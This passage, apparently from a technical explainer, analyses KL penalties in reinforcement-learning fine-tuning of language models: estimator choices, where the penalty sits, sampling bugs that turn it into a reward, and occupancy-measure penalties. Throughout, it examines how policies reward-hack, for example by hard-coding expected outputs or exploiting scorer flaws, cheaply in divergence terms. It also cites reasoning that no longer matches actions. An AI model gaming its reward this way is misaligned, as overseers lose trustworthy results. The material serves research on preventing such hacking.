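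The estimates are easy to repair for a single token. Zhang and Ba multiply each estimate by the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This factor always equals 1, so the estimate's value stays the same, but the factor's derivative supplies the missing part of the gradient. With this factor, $k_3$ has the right average and the intended gradient, and so does $k_1$ with its own value frozen. The repaired gradient still ignores the divergence of later tokens.

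### In the reward or in the loss

A developer can also subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, which the software doesn't differentiate. The usual update for rewards multiplies this number by $\nabla \ln \pi(y)$, which produces the other half of the formula, $\mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)]$. For $k_1$, that half is the whole gradient. The number subtracted is the sum of log ratios over the response, so it includes the later divergence that each token leads to. Putting $k_1$ in the reward therefore gives a sequence-level penalty in the intended direction. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained on human feedback, used this form. GRPO popularized putting $k_3$ in the loss, which changes the direction of the KL and drops the later divergence.

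Putting $k_3$ in the reward can reverse the penalty's effect. In the coin example, its gradient is −2.25, which pushes the policy towards still more heads. The policy rarely lands tails, so the estimate for tails is large (2.39). This lowers the reward for tails, and the update makes them rarer still. For other coins, the push can be in the right direction, but its size is wrong. Using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss gives −2.25 + 4.44 = 2.20, the correct gradient.

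GRPO adds a complication because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that subtracting a KL penalty from the reward before this normalization changes the objective. For rewards of 0 or 1, normalization alone makes GRPO maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, and it rescales any penalty included in the reward.

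In the extreme case, every answer in a group is correct, so the rewards differ only by their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. Setting β to 0.001 then produces the same update as setting it to 1, and responses that happen to have low log ratios are reinforced at full strength. Without the penalty, the group would produce no update.

To restore the missing term, the paper first normalizes the rewards and then subtracts β times the sum of log ratios from token $t$ onward. This takes one running sum over log ratios that the software has already computed.

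### What happens at low and high divergence

Tang and Munos first checked the mathematics on problems with 100 possible outputs, where they could compute the exact gradient. Differentiating $k_1$ made the divergence grow, probably because the updates were random drift. Differentiating $k_3$ reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, the policy trained with $k_3$ approached the optimum for the opposite KL instead of the intended one.

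Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward for matching the correct answer. They plotted reward against the divergence of whole responses. With $k_1$ in the loss, the model diverged most for a given reward, as expected of a penalty that does nothing. The correct token gradient and $k_3$ in the loss, both at β = 0.001, gave similar curves. Tang and Munos attribute the similarity to low divergence, where the two directions of KL nearly agree, and expect larger differences in long training runs. The comparison mostly concerns the direction of KL, so it is weak evidence about the effect of leaving out later divergence.

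Their other experiment started with the models far apart. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote responses to the same prompts, and training minimized its divergence from a 70-billion-parameter model. This is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, with no reward to trade against the penalty. The choice of gradient mattered here, as $k_3$ in the loss made little progress while the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily. The sequence-level gradient reduced it faster, and two ways of cutting that gradient's random variation made it faster still. One compares each response's log ratio with the average of the others, and the other, for each token, drops the log ratios of the tokens before it, as in the formula above.

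Distillation is a demanding test of whether a gradient minimizes KL. It tests a penalty in reward training less directly, because there a developer usually wants to limit divergence rather than drive it to zero. Still, it shows that the omitted term is large enough to notice in real language models.

### Four configurations on the same task

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in each position. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Their algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, without dividing by a standard deviation.

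| Configuration | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Intended KL, whole response | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some coefficients |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Neither KL | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Opposite KL, token by token | Stable |

Training with $k_1$ in the loss can be unstable even though the expected gradient of $k_1$ is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise causes the instability. The runs that stayed stable performed about as well as runs with no penalty.

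Of the two stable configurations, $k_1$ in the reward did better than $k_3$ in the loss. With β = 0.05, its relative gains in accuracy for Qwen were 6.21% on two mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, they were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the sciences. In a further Qwen comparison at β = 0.1, every configuration with an unbiased gradient, including $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

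These results favour the sequence-level gradient in the intended direction, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from its being sequence-level. Moving from $k_3$ in the loss to $k_1$ in the reward both changes the direction of the KL and adds the divergence at later tokens. A run with $k_2$ in the loss would have changed only the direction, but Shah and colleagues left $k_2$ out. They also found lower entropy with $k_1$ in the reward, but write that this does not directly explain the difference in performance.

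In these experiments, smaller penalty coefficients gave higher accuracy, and training without a penalty did best on a task of predicting the inputs and outputs of code. The penalty helped more in asynchronous training, where the responses come from versions of the policy that are several updates old. On an arithmetic puzzle with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates, both stable configurations prevented an instability that appeared without a penalty. None of the gradients is exact in asynchronous training, because the samples no longer come from the current policy.

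### Does counting later divergence help?

Yao and colleagues tested the missing term more directly. They compared GRPO with no penalty, with the usual $k_3$ penalty in the loss, with the penalty in the reward, and with their own method, which they call FRPO. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The score was pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Averaging their six benchmark scores gives:

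| Model | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Later divergence included (FRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

FRPO had a clear advantage only with the largest model, where it scored higher on all six benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong secondary-school students, it scored 45.2%, compared with 22.0% for the method that puts the penalty in the loss. With the 4-billion-parameter model, FRPO scored lower on the same test, at 42.2% compared with 50.9%. FRPO also uses $k_1$ while the comparison method uses $k_3$, so the direction of the KL changes here too.

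The penalty in the reward collapsed for all three models. This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose best configuration put the penalty in the reward. The likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a step RLOO leaves out. A developer who moves a penalty from the loss to the reward has to check how the algorithm normalizes rewards.

Zhang and Ba disagree and recommend token-level KL for training on reasoning and tool use. They argue that the sequence-level term is unhelpful when responses are long and rewards are reliable. The argument has some merit for long responses, because the sum of log ratios after an early token includes the random variation of every later token. That variation can obscure whether the early token was a good choice.

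The evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to answer questions with a search engine and tested on seven datasets. WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6%, and GRPO with its token-level penalty averaged 31.2%. Replacing GRPO's frozen reference with a moving average of the policy's own weights raised the score to 34.8%. Adding a more exact token-level KL, computed on the 32 most likely tokens plus one sample from the rest, raised it to 42.3%.

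WARP and GRPO are different training methods, so the large gap between them can't be attributed to the penalty alone. A cleaner test would run one algorithm with each gradient in turn and change nothing else. The gain from 34.8% to 42.3% is easier to interpret because both runs used the moving reference and the opposite KL at token level, and it supports measuring more of the vocabulary at each step. With the KL in the intended direction, the same measurement reached only 36.4%, but adding a term that spread probability away from the most likely tokens raised this to 42.5%. The opposite KL can therefore be the better choice for accuracy, even though it is weaker against a rare exploit.

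Nearly all of these experiments rewarded correct answers and tested accuracy, so they show which penalty trains a better problem-solver when the reward is mostly right. Zhang and Ba assume reliable rewards, but a developer most needs the penalty when rewards are unreliable. None of the four papers measured whether accounting for later divergence helps suppress reward hacking. The two-token calculation gives a reason to expect that it would if an innocuous early token enables a later exploit.

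Estimates on whole responses have a further problem in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many positions over several passes. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), using $k_1$ in the loss let the policy drift until the estimate was far below zero. Using $k_3$ produced sudden spikes in the gradient because it contains the probability ratio itself, which can be enormous for a whole response. The paper recommends $k_2$, which uses only the logarithm of the ratio and has the intended gradient.

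### How a penalty can turn into a payment

The true KL is never negative, but $k_1$ is negative whenever the policy gives a sampled token less probability than the reference does. The average of $k_1$ over many samples from the policy still approaches the true KL. It may not if the software samples from something other than the policy's full distribution.

Top-k sampling, for instance, keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Suppose the reference gives 50% to "the", 30% to "a" and 20% to all other words together, while the policy gives them 25%, 15% and 60%, with no other word above 15%. With $k = 2$, the sampler picks "the" 62.5% of the time and "a" 37.5% of the time under either model, so the distribution of sampled text is the same. Yet $k_1$ is ln(1/2) = −0.69 for both words, while the true divergence is at least 0.38 nats. Over 100 such tokens with β =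 0.05, the penalty is negative and adds about 3.5 to the reward.

A minimum length, which prevents the sampler from ending the response before a set number of tokens, can have a stronger effect. Until that point, the policy can put 99% of its probability on the end marker without ending the response, because the sampler ignores the marker. Each token sampled instead then has about a hundredth of its former probability, which makes its $k_1$ about −4.6. Software that generates several responses at once pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. If it includes these in the sum, the policy can also lower the estimate by making them improbable.

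A 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warned about top-k sampling and minimum lengths in its reinforcement learning library, TRL. It said that exploiting a bug caused by these settings can be much easier than learning the real task, and advised sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length. That version gets the minimum-length case backwards, describing the probability of the end marker as low when it should be high. A forum thread, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes another version that describes the case correctly and also covers padding.

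This old advice still applies to any penalty that puts $k_1$ in the reward. $k_3$ can't be negative at any token, and for the halved probabilities above it is 0.31. It still misestimates the divergence under altered sampling, but it can't raise the policy's reward.

In current versions of TRL, where the penalty is applied depends on the algorithm. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* puts $k_3$ in the loss but sets β to zero by default, citing studies that found the penalty inessential. Fast text-generation software and training software can give slightly different probabilities for the same model, so by default TRL also reweights samples by the ratio between the two, within limits. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* subtracts the summed log ratio from the reward, which is the sequence-level form. verl's GRPO instructions add the penalty to the loss, and Shah and colleagues list settings that put $k_1$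 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* covers an older algorithm that TRL now labels experimental. It puts $k_1$ in the reward with a coefficient of 0.05. It also offers $k_3$ as an option and repeats Schulman's remark that $k_3$ "appears to be a strictly better estimator". The remark is true of estimating the divergence's value, but when Shah and colleagues put $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed at every coefficient they tried.

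## How does a large change in behaviour show up as a small penalty in a long response?

The divergence needed to make a behaviour common depends on how rare it was, not on the response's length. A behaviour can go from one response in a hundred to nine in ten with less than 4 nats of divergence. Spread over several thousand tokens, that is very little per token, and at the coefficients many developers use, the penalty reduces the reward only slightly.

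### The smallest possible cost

Sort a model's responses by whether they show some behaviour, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The reference model shows it with probability ε and the policy with probability δ. This yes-or-no label is a summary of the response, so the divergence between whole responses is at least as large as the divergence between labels:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{responses}) \ge \delta \ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} + (1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-\varepsilon}$$

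For a rise from 1% to 90%, the first term is 0.9 × ln 90 = 4.05 and the second is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) = −0.23, which gives 3.82 nats. The divergence equals this minimum if the policy exploits 90 times as often as the reference model but keeps the same proportions among exploits and among other responses. The optimal policy does this whenever all exploits earn one reward and all other responses earn another.

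A penalty of 3.82 nats averages 0.0038 nats per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.00019 over 20,000. The minimum penalty rises only slowly for rarer behaviours, because it depends on the logarithm of their starting frequency. It is 12.1 nats for a behaviour that starts in one response in a million instead of one in a hundred.

Hugging Face's settings for DeepSeek-R1 use a β of 0.001 and allow responses of up to 32,768 tokens. If the penalty adds up the divergence over the response, a divergence of 3.82 nats produces a penalty of 0.0038. A typical task reward is 1 for success, so if only the exploit succeeds, the policy gains 0.89 in average reward before the penalty is subtracted. For the one-in-a-million exploit, the penalty would be 0.012.

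### Averaging and a small coefficient

The number 0.0038 appears both as nats per token and as lost reward only because dividing 3.82 by 1,000 tokens gives the same result as multiplying it by β = 0.001. A small coefficient makes the penalty weak even without averaging over tokens. An exploit that starts at 1% and earns one extra point of reward, as in the earlier programming task, reaches even odds at β = 0.22, which is 218 times 0.001. At β = 0.05 the exploit is already almost certain.

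The effect of averaging depends on where the developer does it. In a training log, it changes only the reported number. In the loss, it may not matter much either. GRPO in its original form divides both the reward term and the penalty term of each response by the response's length, so the balance between them stays the same. But a developer who subtracts the average divergence per token from the reward shrinks the penalty and leaves the reward at full size. The coefficient must then be 218 at 1,000 tokens and about 4,350 at 20,000 to give the exploit even odds. The policy can also halve this penalty by doubling a response's length with text that the reference model would have written anyway.

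Summing the divergence over all tokens avoids the padding problem, but the total can still hide the change. A harmless drift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 20,000 tokens, about five times the divergence needed to make the exploit common. A developer watching the total could easily mistake the exploit's 3.82 nats for more of the same drift.

### How a few tokens carry a change of strategy

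A response consists of an opening, which settles the strategy, and a continuation, which carries it out. By the chain rule, the divergence of the response is the divergence of the opening plus the average divergence of the continuation when both models are given the same opening. Suppose a coding model's first line says whether it will solve the problem or hard-code the expected outputs. If the line says it will hard-code them, the reference model would do so too. If training changes only how often the policy writes that line, the rest of the response adds nothing to the divergence, even though it is now a completely different program.

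*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no reinforcement learning. Forcing Olmo-3-7B to begin its answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

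Reinforcement learning alone raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and that of a similar opening, "Alright,", from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. By the two-outcome formula, these changes require a divergence of at least 0.68 and 1.20 nats, respectively. Averaged over a 5,000-token response, 0.68 nats is 0.00014 per token. When the trained and untrained models were given the same preceding text, the divergence between them peaked in the first two positions and stayed small afterwards.

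Wang and colleagues then let one Olmo model write the opening and the other finish the response. The untrained model scored 77.7% after the trained model's openings, but the trained model scored 43.7% after the untrained model's openings. In this test, each opening ended two tokens after the first blank line, so it was sometimes longer than the two-token cue. Their own training runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why the later tokens stayed close to the reference.

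A token can strongly affect the rest of a response even if it looks unimportant. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of Olmo's training data, the opening "Chicken" became a cue for careful reasoning, and accuracy on responses that began with it rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They also found that some openings led models to refuse requests and others led them to comply. Some models depend less on their opening. None of the openings they tried gave Llama-3.1-8B a useful gain, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions without prompting, gained only two or three points.

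### Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

In other models, the changes are sparse but scattered through the response. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics, one using DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other using SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe. It measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original model and each trained version, which compares both models with their average and cannot exceed 0.69 nats. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. On average, it was largest at the start of responses, with a smaller rise near the end.

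The team also swapped tokens between the trained and untrained models at positions where they diverged. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Training | Swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained responses | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
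| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so these gains came from many small choices rather than a single decisive one. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed far more positions, so the sparsity is not a general result of further training. DAPO shows that it doesn't require a KL penalty either. A low average divergence in a training log may therefore be little help in judging whether the penalty has any effect.

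*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared the highest-ranked tokens in four pairs of untrained and trained models. Reinforcement learning changed the highest-ranked token at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, usually to the untrained model's second- or third-ranked token. The untrained model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher at these positions than elsewhere, meaning its predictions were less certain there.

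When Akgül and colleagues replaced the untrained model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement, they recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly. This result was guaranteed, because both models always output their top-ranked token and the procedure therefore reproduces the trained model's response. A better test used the trained model's tokens only where the untrained model's entropy was above a fixed threshold, which affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. This matched the trained model exactly in one pair and recovered much of the gain in the others. Random replacements did no better than the untrained model.

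Other measurements are mostly consistent with this. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", and produced a much lower KL divergence than supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face's index also lists a recipe that trains Qwen3 models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and performs as well as or better than training on all tokens.

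The pattern depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) tested a method designed to encourage exploration, which changed far more positions than GRPO did. Among the positions that changed substantially, the top token was also over ten times as likely as under GRPO to be one that the untrained model had given a probability below 0.001.

### Does the penalty fall mainly on execution?

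In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why the penalty might have little effect on decisions. They divide a response into attempts at an answer and decisions about whether to stop or try again. An attempt has $L$ tokens, each with its own log ratio, while a decision has a single log ratio. If a typical log ratio has size $s$, the penalty is about $Ls$ on an attempt and $s$ on a decision, so it would be 100 to 500 times larger on attempts of 100 to 500 tokens. The reward is the same for the whole response, so it affects both equally. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits changes to how the model makes attempts but leaves its decisions relatively free to improve.

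The counting is right if training shifts every token by a similar amount, but the measurements above show that it usually doesn't. The estimate $Ls$ also ignores cancellation. If 500 tokens have log ratios of about 0.01 in size and mixed sign, their absolute values add up to 5, but the expected KL is only about 500 × 0.01²/2 = 0.025 nats because the positive and negative values nearly cancel. Moving a single decision from 1% to 90% adds 3.82 nats, about 150 times as much. If the shift per token stays the same, the penalty on execution grows with length, but it can still be smaller than the penalty on the decision.

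When the penalty is in the reward, a decision to try again is also penalised for any divergence in the attempt that follows. Zhao and colleagues include this in their equations, where the total penalty for trying again grows with the length of the next attempt and only the immediate part is independent of length. A token-level gradient leaves out later divergence, so only the immediate part remains. Their theory assumes a penalty in the reward, but their experiment used one in the loss, where the claim about decisions fits better.

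Their worked example has a more basic error. A model answers "What is 7 × 8?" correctly 59.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the reference model, which gives a log ratio of 0.041. Zhao and colleagues multiply this by 8 because the answer has eight tokens, but the probability of a whole answer already includes all its tokens. In their calculation, the penalty's gradient is 0.186 for the sampling parameter and 0.079 for the decision to try again. Without the factor of 8, the gradients are 0.003 and 0.021, so the decision has the larger gradient. The corrected example no longer supports the theory, although one sampled response doesn't establish the opposite rule.

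Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then tested it on other sizes. On three-digit by six-digit problems, reinforcement learning reached 90% accuracy, against 49% for supervised training on examples with corrections. On the hardest problems, the reinforcement learning model still rejected about 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while the supervised model rejected almost none. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the decisions. It doesn't show that the KL penalty directed learning towards them, because the reinforcement learning run used β = 0.001 and wasn't compared with a run without a penalty.

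### Separate penalties for separate segments

A developer can give different parts of a response different penalty coefficients. Most published schemes do this to improve accuracy, and they tend to loosen the penalty where the model makes its choices. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) puts a stronger penalty on low-entropy tokens, to protect factual knowledge, and a weaker one on high-entropy tokens, to allow new reasoning. In its experiments, removing the penalty made training collapse, while a uniform penalty slowed learning and lowered final performance. Akgül and colleagues go further with a method that needs no reinforcement learning, changes only high-entropy tokens, and holds all the others close to the original model. Allowing more change at high-entropy tokens is an efficient way to improve reasoning if the reward is reliable, but if the reward favours an exploit,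 the penalty may be weakest at the tokens where the policy chooses that exploit.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adjusts the penalty to make responses shorter. It keeps the full penalty on tokens it classes as essential to the reasoning. Once a response exceeds its length limit, the method removes the penalty from all other tokens and lowers their probability instead. This makes sense for repetition, but a token wrongly classed as redundant also loses the penalty that would keep it close to the reference model.

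Another option is to stop training one segment directly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* does this for final answers, because training on a majority-vote reward collapsed. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to almost everything, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The paper removes the reward's gradient from the answer tokens, so only the reasoning can change in response to the reward. The version covered by the paper's proof also removes the penalty from those tokens. Across nine benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 35.2%, compared with 32.6% for the best checkpoint of majority voting and 35.6% for training with the correct answers.

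The proof that this prevents collapse is weaker than the result. It assumes that making every answer agree by changing the reasoning would mean changing a constant fraction of the reasoning tokens, so the penalty would grow with length. But changing a few decisive tokens could redirect the reasoning, with a penalty that doesn't grow with length. Updates to the shared weights can also change the answer tokens, even when those tokens contribute no gradient.

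A developer worried about exploits might do the reverse and penalize decisions strongly, but this can go wrong under the two-coefficient objective from earlier. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses open by announcing an exploit and then carry it out. The other 99% open honestly, but one in a thousand of those ends in the exploit anyway. The coefficient is 0.5 on the opening and 0.001 on the continuation, and the reward is 1 for the exploit and 0 for anything else. The policy can keep opening honestly 99% of the time and exploit the flaw afterwards. The penalty on the continuation is then at most 0.001 × ln 1000 ≈ 0.007, and the penalty on the opening is almost zero. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found in June 2026 that even a penalty with a single coefficient over all tokens was associated with reasoning that no longer matched what the model did.

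Finding the right tokens is also difficult. *Sparse but Critical* found that "the" was among the most frequent words at positions with high divergence, yet most occurrences of "the" had hardly changed. A fixed list of important words would therefore mostly pick the wrong positions. Entropy is a better guide, but DAPO also changed some choices where the untrained model's entropy was low.

Even a well-placed penalty holds back good decisions along with bad ones. Suppose an exploit is possible only after one opening, which the policy initially uses 1% of the time. If the reward is 1 for the exploit and 0 otherwise, a penalty coefficient of 0.5 on the opening limits its use to 7%. The same coefficient would also limit Olmo's useful "Okay" opening, which starts at 14%. Responses that begin with "Okay" are about 78% accurate. The untrained model's overall accuracy is 42%, so responses with other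 openings would have to average about 36%. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, use of "Okay" would rise only to 27%, and overall accuracy to about 48%. With no penalty on the opening, the policy could use "Okay" every time and reach 78%.

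## What if the harm lies in the situations reached and not in single actions?

A policy can stay close to its reference model in every situation and still reach situations that the reference model rarely reaches. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the patient's insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. The policy learns to give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference model would, and the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

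The usual penalty compares the two models' distributions over actions in each state the policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues propose instead comparing how often the two models visit each state and take each action there.

### What an occupancy measure records

A policy's *occupancy measure* gives the share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

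A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of discounted time the policy spends on each pair of state and action. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's discounted average reward is the expected reward of a state and action drawn from this distribution, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same true reward and the same proxy reward.

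A simplified model shows how small changes in dose add up. Suppose doses vary around the reference model's average with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy lowers that average by 0.1. The action divergence is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats per step. If 99% of any excess blood sugar carries over to the next step, the shortfalls eventually raise average blood sugar by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 units, while the random variation in doses gives blood sugar a standard deviation of 7.1 units. The two distributions of blood sugar then differ by 1.0 nats, about 200 times the divergence per step.

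If the policy instead alternated between giving 0.1 too little and 0.1 too much, the action divergence would still be 0.005 nats, but blood sugar would move by only about 0.05 units. An action penalty is therefore the same for a harmful drift and a harmless wobble.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference model visits. Elsewhere the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong. In their traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The policy that maximizes it parks a car on the on-ramp forever, so highway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference model.

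Let $G$ be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference model, and $G_{\mathrm{true}}$ its gain in average true reward. Each gain is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference model. Their main theorem is

$$G_{\mathrm{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\Big)$$

Here χ² (chi-squared) is another divergence, the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1$ over the policy's visits. The proof of the bound rescales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, then subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference model, this difference has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new occupancy measure can move its mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$.

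A developer who subtracts $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward is therefore maximizing a lower bound on the true improvement. Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference model. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound can't exceed $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. That factor is 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9, so weaker proxies have a lower limit despite the factor $1/r$ in the bound.

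The guarantee doesn't cover policies that do anything the reference model never does. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound can't rise above zero. And a developer can't calculate $r$ without knowing the true reward, at least on a sample.

### Why an average of action divergences gives no bound

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no action penalty can give such a guarantee. Their result covers any penalty that is an increasing function of the discounted per-step average of an f-divergence, such as KL or χ². For each of these penalties, they construct an environment where a policy raises the penalized proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

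This seems to conflict with the chain rule, under which action divergences add up to the divergence between whole trajectories. A state summarizes the trajectory that led to it, so a penalty on trajectories should, if anything, overstate the change in states.

Their construction explains the discrepancy. In one state the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1. In a second state, which the policy can't leave, the true reward is −1 and the proxy is +1. (Two more states, where the rewards agree, supply the correlation.) At each step the reference model moves from the first state to the second with a probability of 1%, and the policy does so with a probability of 2%. With $r = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the numbers are:

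| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Change in proxy reward | +0.083 |
| Change in true reward | −0.083 |
| Action KL, discounted average per step | 0.0003 nats |
| KL between occupancy measures | 0.014 nats |
| Action KL, discounted total | 0.033 nats |

The average is the total multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 here. One unusual action is enough to reach the second state, and the policy then collects the higher proxy reward at every later step. The coefficient on the average must be about 250 to make this policy a net loss. With γ = 0.999 and switching probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the rewards hardly change, but the average falls tenfold and the coefficient needed rises to about 2,600. Laidlaw and colleagues choose γ after fixing the penalty, so they can always make the average small enough that the penalty doesn't outweigh the gain in proxy reward.

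The total doesn't shrink in this way. By the data-processing inequality, the discounted total of the action KLs is at least as large as the KL between occupancy measures in any environment. A developer can therefore limit the change in occupancy by limiting the total. But this limit can be far too strict, because the total also includes changes that cancel out, like the alternating doses.

The χ² bound correctly withholds approval from the policy in the table, since it allows for a loss of true reward of up to 0.125. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter version. In the same units as before, the worst possible change in true reward is

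$$r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

This gives a loss of at most 0.085, very close to the actual 0.083.

### Why χ² rises faster than KL for rare states

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while χ² averages the ratio itself. Suppose the policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the reference model spends 0.1%. The ratio is 100, so this state adds 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 to the KL and about 10 to χ². If the reference model spent only 0.001% of its time there, the state would add 0.92 to the KL and about 1,000 to χ². The χ² penalty grows tenfold even after the square root used in the bound, while the KL doubles.

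The same difference appears in the earlier programming task, where an exploit starts at 0.5% of outputs and earns a reward of 2. For small changes, χ² is about twice the KL, so a χ² coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to a KL coefficient of 1. With plain χ², the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $1 + r - \bar r$, where $r$ is now the output's reward and $\bar r$ is the reference model's average reward. The exploit rises to 1.2%, compared with 2% under KL. If the exploit earned 10 instead of 2, it would make up 98% of outputs under KL and 5% under χ², because the probability grows exponentially with reward under KL and only linearly under χ². The difference matters most for heavy-tailed rewards, where a few outputs score extremely high, though χ² limits rare good behaviour just as strongly.

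### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each penalty in five environments, with five random seeds per setting. Besides diabetes and traffic, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. They also used a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, but where a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. The fifth environment was RLHF on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a small one as the proxy. These are the median true rewards at each method's best coefficient, where higher is better:

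| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | State-action KL | State-action χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
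| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

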